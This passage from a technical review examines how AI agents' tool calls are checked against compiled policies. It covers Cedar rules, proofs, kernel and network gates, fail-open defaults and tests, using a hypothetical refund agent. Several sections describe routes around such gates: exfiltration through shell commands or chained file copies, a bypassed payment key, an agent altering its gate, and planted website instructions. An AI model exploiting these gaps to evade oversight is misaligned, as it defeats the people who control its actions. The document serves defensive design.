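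The violations that got through point to gaps in the compiled policy. Of the 40 in retail, 21 broke clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 involved confirmation, mostly because the compiled confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. The structural checks still all passed, because they only test whether existing rules are well formed. A default-deny policy would have refused a call if the compiler had missed its permission, but would still have allowed the call if the compiler had missed only a condition on that permission.

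The hand-written rules needed correcting too. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the calls independently. It agreed with their checker only about half the time, so they examined each disagreement about the clauses the checker covers. Of these 77 disagreements, Claude was factually wrong in 30, and 43 were differences of interpretation, including 24 about whether one "yes" covers several changes. Three were violations that the checker had missed. The measured violation rate counts only what the rules cover, so when Yu and colleagues added two rules for the missed violations, the retail rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour was the same.

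The compiler is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the compilation. Yu and colleagues publish the compiled rules and the hand-written checker, so outsiders can still inspect the output.

### Block rates and a Cedar policy that allows by default

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) compile an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. They work for Sondera, which has released its enforcement software as open source. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules and two critics review them. The hard critic is ordinary software that checks syntax, compares the rules with the tool schema and looks for conflicting or vacuous rules. If it finds errors, Gemini 3 Pro gets up to three more attempts. The soft critic uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the rules match the original text. Mondl and colleagues don't report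 how often either critic finds a real mistake.

They tested the system on the medical policy that Hong and colleagues wrote for MedAgentBench. By their count, the policy has 88 rules, of which Hong and colleagues coded 23 by hand. A comment in the compiled file gives a total of 56 items, and Hong and colleagues counted 57 requirements in their own analysis, described earlier. Any claim about how much of a policy a compiler covers depends on which total it uses. Numbering the policy's statements, as with R1 to R6, would avoid the problem.

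Mondl and colleagues then applied their Cedar rules to recorded runs of the medical agent. In the runs that Hong and colleagues' hand-written checks had already protected, the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs (55.7%) and 42 of 49 adversarial ones (85.7%). Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy. That probably explains part of the difference, because the Cedar rules include requirements that the hand-written checks left out.

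A block rate counts refusals without showing whether they were right. Many of the runs only retrieve data, but among the ordinary runs that tried to write to a medical record, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of 86. A gate that refused every write would have blocked all 86. Measuring correctness would require independent labels for which of those writes the policy permits, and the study has none.

One rule, which fired 280 times, gives a reason for doubt. It requires any priority stated in a service request to be "stat", the medical term for immediate. The written policy is almost the opposite, since an agent should not mark a request as urgent unless the user asked for it. Mondl and colleagues took the "stat" rule from the code of Hong and colleagues' test server and acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the policy. Another compiled rule does enforce the policy by forbidding "stat" when the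 user hasn't mentioned urgency. Together, the two rules allow a non-urgent request only if it states no priority.

The study's table of rule firings also includes a rule named "default_allow". The appendix prints it in full:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

This rule permits every request and all the other compiled rules are prohibitions, so the policy allows by default, like the one in the insurance tutorial. If an update gave the medical agent a tool for deleting records, only a few general prohibitions, such as the one that stops the agent after a tool error, could block calls to it.

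Mondl and colleagues describe their enforcement as fail-closed, which only determines what happens when the policy engine breaks. To make the policy default-deny, a drafter could delete the general permit, write one permit for each approved tool and keep the prohibitions.

### Tracing rules and statements

Readers can trace each prohibition in the compiled Cedar file to its source, because its label names either a section of the policy or a line of the server's code. The label on the "stat" rule shows that it came from code, even though the rule's name suggests a section of the policy. The comments also list the statements that have no rule and give the reasons. Five privacy statements, for example, have no rule because they concern how the agent words its answers, which these rules can't evaluate.

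A complete trace links each permit to the review statement that authorizes it, and each statement to a rule or an entry in the list of gaps. A permit without a statement suggests unapproved authority, and accounting for every statement ensures that none is dropped during translation. NOMOS keeps the source clause with each rule, but it proposed candidates from only 6 of the 8 airline sections and 8 of the 12 retail sections. A trace that started from the statements would show what happened to the other sections.

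Software can check that every link exists, but it can't tell whether the linked rule is right. The medical policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The compiled rule forbids requests for more than 50 results. According to a comment in the file, whoever wrote the rule chose that limit. The link is correct and the limit may be reasonable, but the limit isn't in the policy. A reviewer who follows the link can at least see that someone added it and consider whether to approve it.

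### Comparing two versions of R2

Suppose the shop has approved the R2 rule with its limit of 10,000 cents, and an engineer later edits the file and leaves the limit at 100,000. The shop can compare the two versions with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once and, if so, finds an example. Yu and colleagues report that Progent, a system that generates a separate policy for each task, uses a solver to classify policy updates as narrowing or expanding.

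Let m mean that the customer numbers match, and let a be the amount in cents. The two rules permit a refund under these conditions:

- Old: m and 0 < a ≤ 10,000
- New: m and 0 < a ≤ 100,000

The solver first searches for a request that the new rule permits and the old one doesn't. Such a request must satisfy m and 10,000 < a ≤ 100,000. This is possible, so the solver returns an example, such as a refund of 10,001 cents. It then searches for a request that only the old rule permits and finds none, because every amount up to 10,000 is also below 100,000. The edit therefore only expands the agent's authority, and the shop can require a new approval for any edit of this kind.

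This comparison covers every possible amount, unlike a set of tests. It would therefore detect even a change from "at most 10,000" to "less than 10,000", which affects only refunds of exactly 100 dollars.

A comparison of two versions can't show that the first was right. If the drafter had typed 100,000 at the start, a later unchanged version would pass. Both versions above also permit two refunds of 100 dollars on the same order, so the solver doesn't report that they differ from R2 on this point. With the structured form, the shop could generate the old version from the record. The solver would then compare the policy with what the reviewers entered, provided the form and the policy use the same terms.

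### Contract proofs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses proofs in a similar way. A language model writes a policy as a Python function, together with a contract of preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The usual notation is {C_pre} p {C_post}, where p is the policy function. A program called Nagini tries to prove that p meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

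For R2, the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if the amount is at most 10,000 cents. Nagini would then reject a function with a limit of 100,000. But a language model also writes the contract, and if it puts 100,000 in both the contract and the function, the proof succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is meaningful only if the user has checked that the contract reflects what they want.

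Their system helps with that check by asking the user about any ambiguities it finds. For R2, a useful question would be whether the limit applies to one refund or the whole order. When no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation itself. For a design review, that would let software make a decision that belongs to the reviewers.

The published results don't isolate the contribution of the proofs. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. A simpler defence, which asks a language model whether an action complies with the policy, also reduced the rate to zero, although the agent completed fewer tasks. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate had already reached zero before the proof step was added.

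A function proved to meet its contract can still give wrong answers in use. On a benchmark of access rules for web tasks, about 9% of VeriGuard's refusals with GPT-4o were mistaken. The contract may have been wrong, or the model that reads the function's arguments from the agent's data may have made errors, and the proof doesn't cover either possibility.

### Generated tests

Tests are easier to write than contracts. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compiles company policies into Python code that guards each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model writes examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it. The system turns these into tests and revises the code until they pass. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests measures the quality of the result.

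The separate set matters because the generated tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If the model treats R2 as a limit on each refund, it will write one test that a 60-dollar refund is allowed and another that a 120-dollar refund is denied, and the R2 rule will pass both. Someone who understands R2 would add a test with two 60-dollar refunds on one order, and the rule would fail it. The shop could ask its reviewers to supply a few such cases for each statement, which takes less skill than reading Cedar.

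Even good tests can only check what the code has access to. The guards that Zwerdling and colleagues generate do not receive the conversation history, according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a language model as an alternative checker. The guards therefore can't enforce requirements such as asking the customer for confirmation first.

### Reading the rules back

Another way to involve people who don't read code is to translate the rules back into English. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes such a check for access-control policies in general, not for agents. According to the paper, the check is needed because a rule that names the wrong resource passes the structural checks as long as that resource exists. This also applies to Cedar.

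One language model call rewrites each rule as a sentence. A second call compares that sentence with the original sentence in the review and the two sentences before it, and flags any difference. A person then checks each flag against the original sentence and the exported rule. The policy takes effect only after that person has cleared every flag.

An accurate sentence for the R2 rule would be "The agent may refund up to 100 dollars in each call on behalf of the signed-in customer." A reviewer who remembers R2 should notice that "in each call" has replaced "per order in total". If the rule wrongly set the limit at 100,000 cents, the sentence would include "up to 1,000 dollars", which is even easier to spot.

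The check fails if the model that rewrites the rule ignores the difference and writes the expected "per order". The judge can also miss a discrepancy, and nobody would then see the error because people look only at what the judge flags. For a policy with three permits, the shop can avoid the second problem by showing the reviewers every sentence. It can reduce the first by giving the model that rewrites the rules only the Cedar text, without the original statements.

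## Whether every action reaches the gate

Even a policy that matches the review exactly works only if every action reaches the gate (coverage), the facts the gate uses are accurate, and the agent can't change the gate (integrity). How the shop can meet these conditions depends largely on where the gate runs.

### Four places for a gate

A refund passes through several layers of software. The host receives the model's tool call and sends it to the refund tool. That tool runs under an operating system, which opens a network connection to the payment company. The shop could put a gate at any of these layers.

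| Place | What the gate can read | What it misses | Statements it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The conversation, the tool's name and its arguments | What the tool does once it starts | R1, R3, and R2 if it keeps a total for each order |
| In front of the tools | The tool's name, its arguments, the sign-in token and the tool's response | The conversation, and calls that take another route | The same, with one total for all copies of the agent |
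| The operating system | Programs, files and connections, including those a script starts | Amounts and customer numbers inside a request, and changes inside remote services | None |
| The network | Destinations, and the contents of requests it can decrypt | Everything that stays on the machine | None, unless it decrypts and interprets each request |

A gate in either of the first two places could also track what the agent has read and so enforce a strict version of R4. Moving the gate does not affect R5 or R6.

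The operating system and the network are poorly suited to deciding the shop's rules, but they are good places to make sure every action goes through the gateway. In the earlier case of the forgotten payment key, a network rule that let the agent's machine reach only the gateway would have blocked the refund without checking the amount.

### Hooks in the agent's software

A gate inside the host can act only at the points where the host allows it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes making one central decision about each action and enforcing it through existing controls on the network, identity, the agent's machine and data. The design relies on seven points in the agent's loop: forming a plan, retrieving information, selecting a tool, filling in its arguments, sending the call, receiving the response and sealing the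 audit record.

Tallam considers the plan the most powerful point to check, because the gate can evaluate the whole sequence of actions before any of them happens. But Tallam acknowledges that most current agent software provides the least explicit hook there. In an agent that runs as a single loop, the plan may be no more than the text the model is about to generate, which leaves the gate nothing separate to check. Most existing systems check each call as the agent sends it. That is the last chance to stop an action rather than reverse it, but the gate then has less information about what the agent was trying to do.

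The design also needs the host to pause the agent, save its state and replace the proposed call with a corrected one. Tallam gives agent developers a checklist of the state to save at each point. An organisation that buys its agent from a vendor may be unable to add a missing hook. Tallam argues for the design's main properties but does not formally prove them. The tests covered only the decision-making core, so the design's behaviour around a live agent is unknown.

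The shop loses little if its host has no hook for plans, because everything the gate needs for R1, R2 and R3 is available when the agent sends the call.

### A gateway in front of the tools

According to Microsoft, the Model Context Protocol, the common interface between agents and tools, has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds one between the agent's client and the tool servers. The toolkit checks every call it receives against rules written in Cedar, Rego or a simpler format, and inspects the responses. In the shop's system, AWS's gateway is also between the client and the tool servers.

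As of April 2026, the toolkit checked each call separately and could not detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls. Microsoft also rated the toolkit's coverage of unregistered tool servers as partial. If somebody connects the agent directly to a new server, calls to that server never reach the gateway, so default-deny can't block them.

The shop can close this gap by making its tools accept requests only from the gateway. It can't do that for tools that other people run, so it also needs the network rule described above.

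### Why a shell weakens rules about named tools

The shop's Cedar rules work because each tool has a narrow purpose and separate arguments. Suppose the shop adds a shell tool so that the agent can resize customers' photographs. The tool runs any command the model writes, and its only argument is the text of that command. Resizing a photograph and copying a file of customer orders are now calls to the same tool with different text, and a permit for that tool covers anything the agent's account can do on the machine.

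If the gate blocked commands by searching their text for forbidden words, the policy would go back to permitting anything not on a list of prohibitions. The text also may not show what a command will do, because the command can run a script that the gate hasn't checked or contain values that the machine fills in only when the command runs.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) write one policy in two ways to show the difference. Their example, adapted here to the shop, has a harmless file, daily.txt, that the agent may upload to a courier's website, and a sensitive file, orders.csv. The agent uploads daily.txt, copies orders.csv over it, and uploads daily.txt again. The gate should allow the first upload and refuse the second.

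Both rules use Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier calls. If the agent has separate tools for copying, writing and uploading files, the rule is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"UploadFile", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"WriteFile"::response{ input.path: context.input.path }
  since within 24h
  Action::"CopyFile"::request{
    input.src: "orders.csv",
    input.dst: context.input.path
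  }
};
```

It refuses to upload any file that the agent copied from orders.csv in the past 24 hours and hasn't rewritten since. If the agent has only a shell, the closest equivalent is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Shell", resource)
when { context.input.command like "curl*daily.txt*" }
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
  Action::"Shell"::request{
    input.command: "cp orders.csv daily.txt"
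  }
};
```

Dogwood can match part of the current command, but it can match an earlier command only by its exact text. The second rule therefore detects only one way of writing the copy command and misses the many other ways to copy a file.

Even with separate tools, a rule for one copy doesn't apply if the agent copies orders.csv to a temporary file and then copies that file to daily.txt. The author has to write another rule for two copies. With *m* tools that can copy data and chains of up to *k* copies, the policy needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 39 for three tools and up to three copies. A single rule against uploading anything written after the agent read orders.csv would catch every chain, but it would also block harmless files.

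### Checking effects instead of commands

Sistla and colleagues built Tether, which checks what a command does by running it in a disposable layer on top of the machine's files and recording its system calls (its requests to the operating system). A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates this activity into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. It forwards a request or keeps changes to files only if the policy permits every action so far.

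Each file *f* has a label σ(f), such as Public or Sensitive, and T is the label of everything the agent has read. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as strict as both. Two of the update rules are:

- Reading file *r*: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r).
- Copying file *s* to *d*: σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d), where loc(d) is the label on the location of the destination folder.

In the shop's example, daily.txt starts as Public, so Tether allows the first upload. The copy changes the file's label to Sensitive, so Tether refuses the second upload even though the command is the same. The label carries through any number of copies, so one rule can replace the 39 patterns.

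Tether can't always track what a program does with the data it reads. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, which can cause a false denial.

Several of Tether's properties have machine-checked proofs in Lean:

- Adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal by an existing rule.
- One policy can require another, and nothing in the first can then override a refusal by the second.
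- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

Sistla and colleagues also proved that seven statements about the policy in their experiments hold for action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that starts without data labelled Secret never receives any.

All these proofs concern the eleven kinds of action and assume that Tether has translated the system calls into them correctly. The researchers tested the translation but did not prove it correct. A program generated workflows with known data flows, ran them with randomly chosen commands, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. The guarantee also depends on the accurate-facts and integrity conditions, which here require that the operating system, the recording software, the file layer and the proxy work properly and that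 the agent cannot alter the monitor.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system-administration agents. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands before they run.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
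| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 100% covers only runs in which Tether could record and interpret every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database operations, although a stricter policy could block many of those operations. They also left out attacks that involve no forbidden data flow, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no monitor of this kind can make.

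The policy may also do worse on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined it by testing drafts on runs from the benchmarks. The policy ends with "default allow", so the results don't measure how well default-deny works. Tether's language also accepts "default deny", but using it would probably cause more false denials.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 involved undeclared websites. A reviewer might want the gate to stop those. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

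Tether would suit the shop's shell tool better than its refund tool. None of the eleven actions includes an amount of money or a customer number, so a Tether policy couldn't express R1 or the limit in R2.

### Rules in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to open files, start other programs and make connections. ActPlane applies its rules to the agent and every program the agent starts, so a script is subject to the same rules as a direct command. It also labels programs, files and connections, and can enforce an order of events, such as running the tests before committing code.

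An ActPlane rule has one of three effects: "block", "kill" or "notify". Only "block" acts as a gate, because it refuses an operation before it happens. "Kill" ends the program after the operation, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. An operation that matches no rule goes ahead, so an author who wants default-deny for network destinations, for example, has to write a rule that blocks every destination not on an allowed list.

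Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects to find out how many written rules the kernel could enforce. The files contained 1,361 rules about the agent's behaviour, of which ActPlane can check 607, or about 45%. Another 38% depend on the contents of files, and 17% concern reasoning or style. A language model translated the 607 rules into ActPlane's language. Of the resulting clauses, 66% only notify the agent and 29% block an action. A design review would probably contain more prohibitions than these instruction files.

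#### Rules loaded before the agent starts

In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the first set of rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. The agent can add more rules as it works, for example after learning which command runs the project's tests. The kernel rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule.

A compromised agent could write useless rules for itself, so Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for the first set of rules, which is loaded before the agent starts. They describe the agent's own rules as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. Rules compiled from a design review therefore belong in the first set. Loading a rule early protects it from the agent but doesn't make it correct. A rule that a language model wrote five minutes before the start gets the same protection as one that the reviewers approved.

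#### Measurements

In the main test, agents replayed 190 recorded runs based on 38 rules. Of the 190 runs, 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. A violation counted as corrected if the system caught it and the agent then complied. A language model judged the outcome.

| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs handled correctly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that checks each call | 44 | 48 |
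| Text patterns applied to each call | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

These scores combine the gate's performance with the agent's reaction. ActPlane without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, close to the full version's 77.2%, but agents usually didn't comply after an unexplained refusal. Detection is the better measure of coverage, and the three systems that check tool calls detected only 34% to 40%. Their scores were close to zero on one group of violations that happened inside other programs.

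Even with its gate in a good position, ActPlane missed nearly a quarter of the violations, largely because the translated rules were too narrow. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of its 18 errors on compliant runs. After the language model revised the rules once, using evidence from the missed runs, detection rose to 94.7%. Zheng and colleagues measured this on the same runs, so the revised rules may do worse on others.

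In a second test, agents attempted 361 workplace tasks designed to require something unsafe. Without ActPlane, 106 ended in an unsafe result. ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. A language model wrote each policy after reading the task, which often named the unsafe act. Reviewers who write a policy in advance don't have that information.

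The remaining 28 unsafe results included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside a separate service, such as a database. A refund is also a change inside a separate service, so the shop couldn't rely on ActPlane alone for R2.

ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules in force. In a heavier test, compiling the Linux kernel, the slowdown reached 8.4% with 100 rules.

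### Limits of network rules

A network gate can restrict where the agent connects, but the same destination may serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. For example, a mail service uses one address for all its customers' messages, so a rule about destinations can't decide R3. Encryption also usually hides each message's recipient and text from the gate. Tether's proxy has this problem because it decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated websites in its tests.

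Even a gate that reads a request may be unable to determine where the request's contents came from. Sistla and colleagues wrote their file-upload example for OpenShell, an NVIDIA product that combines file permissions with network rules. OpenShell can identify which program opened a connection and inspect the request, but its policy cannot connect the uploaded text with the sensitive file, so it allows both uploads.

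### When a tool does more than its description says

A call can pass through the gate and still have an effect that the policy would have blocked, as with the earlier refund tool that adds postage. A tool's description is weak evidence that it has no such effects, because the tool's supplier writes the description.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe a way to check tools before an agent may use them. Their system collects four kinds of evidence:

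1. It extracts what the tool claims to do from its description and documentation.
2. It records the tool's system calls, which reveal whether it opens files, starts programs or uses the network.
3. It runs the tool with sample inputs and imitation services, and records the effects.
4. If the source code is available, it looks for behaviour that the trial runs didn't trigger.

The system compares the tool's description with its observed effects and records each mismatch, such as undeclared network access, as a fact. A separate set of rules then determines whether to reject, restrict or admit the tool.

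Ravindran and Deochake tested this on 16 tools. Eight were harmless. The other eight were modified versions of real open-source tools, with hidden harmful behaviour and unchanged descriptions. With logical rules making the decision, the results were:

| Evidence used | Harmful tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Description and system calls | 5 | 0 |
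| The above and effects in trial runs | 6 | 0 |
| The above and source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions alone did no better than chance. With trial runs included, a simple scoring program, a language model and the logical rules all reached 88% accuracy, so the improvement came mainly from the added evidence. Source code exposed one more harmful tool, but it also led the rules to reject two harmless tools with powerful functions. The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

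The sample is too small to give reliable error rates. Because Ravindran and Deochake chose half the tools for their harmful behaviour, it also can't show how often published tools differ from their descriptions. In a second test, the system had to allow or block 20 tool uses during a task, and it got all 20 right. But the researchers designed the cases together with the rules, and they regard the result as a check that the rules work as intended.

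A trial run could have revealed the postage problem, but only if a test order included postage. The imitation payment service would then have received 110 dollars instead of 95, although the tool's description promises to refund the stated amount. The tool's supplier can also change the code after the test, so the shop would have to repeat the test for each new version.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

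If the agent can change the gate, the policy restricts the agent only as long as it leaves the gate unchanged. Even an agent that isn't malicious may edit one of the gate's settings because that seems to be part of fixing an error.

The agent must be unable to change the program that makes the decision, the policy, the gate's settings, the list of approved tools, or the records the gate reads, such as supervisors' approvals and refund totals. For each of these, the shop can check which accounts and keys allow changes and whether the agent can use any of them.

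A gate inside the agent's software is the hardest to protect, especially if the agent has a shell, because the gate and the agent may run under the same account on the same machine. A gateway can run on another machine under its own account, so that the agent can only send it requests. A gate in the operating system is safe from ordinary programs but not from one with full administrative rights. Zheng and colleagues exclude a compromised kernel from their guarantee, and Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from Tether's isolated environment.

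The shop could run the gateway on a separate machine, keep the payment key with the refund tool behind the gateway, and allow the agent's machine to connect only to the gateway and the model's provider. The agent would then have no payment key to misuse and no direct route to the payment company. Customers' data would still leave the shop through the connection to the provider, which bypasses the gateway, so the reviewers would have to approve that flow separately.

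## Declared, enforced and observed behaviour in operation

Once the shop's agent is live, the set of actions the review record approves (D), the set the running gate lets through (E) and the set the agent has carried out so far (O) can all differ. D is the same set as A in the earlier comparison of the policy with the review. E can be larger than the set the written policy permits, because a gate in log-only mode lets every call through. O includes actions that bypassed the gate.

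If all five conditions of the guarantee hold, then O ⊆ E ⊆ D. Everything the agent did went through the gate, and the gate lets through only what the reviewers approved.

### Four mismatches

| Mismatch | Refund-agent case | Where the shop can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared but refused (in D, not in E) | A supervisor approves a 120-dollar refund, and the gate refuses it. | The gate's log, if the agent tried the call |
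| Permitted but never declared (in E, not in D) | The gate allows a second 60-dollar refund on the same order. | Tests, or a comparison of the log with the record |
| Permitted but never used (in E, not in O) | The agent may email customers, but for three months it has answered only in the chat. | The gate's log |
| Observed but not permitted (in O, not in E) | The agent uses a forgotten key to send a refund straight to the payment company. | The payment company's records |

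A log of refusals contains both correct and false denials, so someone has to compare the refused calls with the review record. Some false denials never appear in the log, because AgentCore hides tools that the policy would always deny. If the drafter had forgotten the permit for emails, the log would contain no refused emails. Testing one approved action for each statement would reveal the missing permit.

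The second 60-dollar refund appears in the log as an ordinary permitted call. The shop can find it by adding up the refunds on each order, but only after the money has gone out. The shop needs to test or analyse the rules to find such a gap beforehand.

An unused permission is easy to find by counting calls, but an agent that has not sent an email in three months may still need to send one later.

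The gate can't log a call it never received. To find the refund sent with the forgotten key, the shop has to match each refund on the payment company's statement with a permitted call in the log. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, proposes a shared log that combines events from the tools' gateway and the network. The log doesn't rely on the model's account of its own actions, because an attacker who can influence the actions can also influence the account. The design also calls for operators to state where the log has gaps, for example because of encrypted traffic or a failed logging service.

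### Settings that change the default

Whether a gate denies by default depends on more than its rules. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can check tool calls against rules written in Rego. According to AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, a call that matches no rule gets the status "not-applicable", and the SDK then runs the tool. The example policy in the documentation sets this default explicitly:

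```
default decision := { "decision": "not-applicable" }
```

One rule in the example allows four read-only commands of Git, a program for managing code. The rule restricts nothing, even though it looks like a list of permitted commands, because the SDK would also run any other Git command except the one a separate rule denies. Another rule makes on-call engineers wait for approval before using kubectl, a tool for controlling servers. If someone with a different role makes the same call, no rule matches and the call runs without approval.

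Authors can get default-deny by changing "not-applicable" to "deny" in that line. The documentation gives no reason for the permissive default, but the default is consistent with the underlying approval feature. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes tools as running automatically, with developers selecting which calls to check. That is convenient for adding a few approvals to a working agent, but a policy compiled from a design review needs to deny calls by default.

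The SDK denies the call if the policy engine fails, even when it is set to allow calls by default. Another option, meant for local development, allows every call if no policy file is configured. A live system using this option would run without a policy if it lost the setting for the file's location.

#### Empty lists

RunAgents, a platform for running agents, denies calls that match no policy rule. It can then check a call against a list, called capabilities, of the operations each tool may perform. According to RunAgents' *Policy Model*, the platform skips this check if the list is empty. RunAgents presents capabilities as a way to combine broad policy rules with strict limits on operations.

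Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent submit any request to the payment company, and the shop relies on the capability list to restrict those requests to refunds. If nobody fills in the list, the agent may also be able to create charges. Someone used to Cedar, where an empty set of policies denies everything, could easily misread the empty list as denying everything too. Similarly, a RunAgents policy rule with an empty list of methods covers every method, including deletion.

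#### Monitoring without blocking

Prempti checks the tool calls of coding agents against rules. The team behind Falco, an open-source security monitor, introduced it in May 2026. Prempti's monitor mode, like AgentCore's log-only mode, records a verdict on each call but doesn't block anything. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, recommends starting in this mode so that users can see what their agent touches and adjust the rules. The default mode enforces the rules.

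The AI SDK has an equivalent called shadow mode, which exists because the first version of a policy "almost always denies things you did not mean to." Each log entry contains both the policy's decision and what the SDK did, so a reader can find calls that the policy refused but the SDK ran anyway. If the log contained only the policy's decisions, those calls would appear to have been blocked.

#### When the gate breaks

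Rampart, an open-source policy engine for coding agents, lets commands run unchecked when its service is unreachable. *Threat model*, last reviewed in March 2026, explains that failing closed would lock users out of their own machines. It recommends restarting the service automatically and alerting someone when it goes down. The home page for version 0.9.19 still advertises the approach as "Allow everything, block the dangerous stuff", so Rampart is not presented as default-deny. Users can choose what happens when no rule matches, but even a strict setting has no effect during an outage.

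Cisco's DefenseClaw also allows calls by default if its gateway is unreachable or returns an unusable answer. Cisco's *Fail modes* argues that stopping a developer's tool because the gateway is restarting is worse than a brief gap in monitoring. Users can set each case separately to block calls instead. The scripts that check calls ignore an older setting, claude_code.fail_mode, which remains in the configuration for compatibility and defaults to "closed". Cisco labels it in the editor, but someone who read only the configuration file could conclude that the gate fails closed.

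Failing open is common in this market. Wazuh's product Lumen fails open so that a fault in Lumen never interrupts the user's AI tool, and Wazuh's *Monitor to enforce* confirms that Lumen's policies have no fail-closed setting. Merge's *AI guardrails* describes a checker that also lets calls continue when it fails, but logs each one as a failed evaluation instead of a pass, so the log shows which calls went unchecked.

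In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) take the opposite position for regulated uses, where they consider failing closed the only acceptable default. All three work for Kyvvu, which develops a policy engine, but their argument fits the shop's refund agent. A developer watching a coding agent can catch some mistakes, and loses a working tool if the gate fails closed. The refund agent handles money unattended, and an hour without refunds would probably cost the shop less than an hour of unchecked ones.

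The shop can test for all these settings before launch, using a copy of the system that can't move real money:

| Test | Result the shop wants | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool that no rule mentions | Refused | Unmatched calls fall through |
| Use the payment tool to create a charge | Refused | An empty list is restricting nothing |
| Request a 400-dollar refund | Refused | The gate is only monitoring |
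| Stop the policy engine and request a 50-dollar refund | Refused | The gate fails open |

The tester should check the mock payment system for the refund, because a gate that is only monitoring may log a denial even when the refund went through.

### Declarations without enforcement

Some declarations have no gate of their own. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which the owner of a website states what visiting agents may do there. Suppose the shop's agent also uses a courier's website to track parcels. The courier could publish this rule, in the paper's format, to keep agents away from the button that cancels a delivery:

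```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#cancel-delivery",
  "allowed": false
}
```

The file can also limit how often an agent does something, require a person's confirmation, or point to an interface better suited to software. For behaviour that isn't tied to a single button, the owner writes guidelines in ordinary English, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users.

Marro and colleagues call the file "non-enforceable by design" and give three reasons. Many small websites couldn't afford the infrastructure for enforcement. Leaving enforcement out keeps the format simple and stable. It also lets enforcement methods develop without changing what the file means.

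An agent's developer can still enforce part of the courier's file. If the agent uses an automated browser, the software that controls the browser can check the rule before each click and block any click on the cancel button. Marro and colleagues wrote a library for this. The English guidelines only go into the model's prompt, so they can't block an action. For the shop, the file therefore changes D if the reviewers decide to respect it, and changes E only if someone installs the check.

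The proposal is modelled on robots.txt, a file that websites have used since 1994 to list the pages web crawlers should avoid. Major search engines generally respect it, but programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it. Marro and colleagues conclude that such files help parties whose interests already align. They expect shops and booking sites to benefit more than sites funded by advertising, which lose revenue when agents visit instead of people.

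The courier's file also comes from an outsider, and a malicious site could put instructions for the agent in its guidelines. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the contents as untrusted. The shop's own policy should therefore take precedence, so that a website's file can add restrictions but not permit anything the reviewers didn't approve.

Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent's own code decides whether to consult the policy engine, and enforced if the agent can't skip the check. Only enforced compliance meets the coverage condition.

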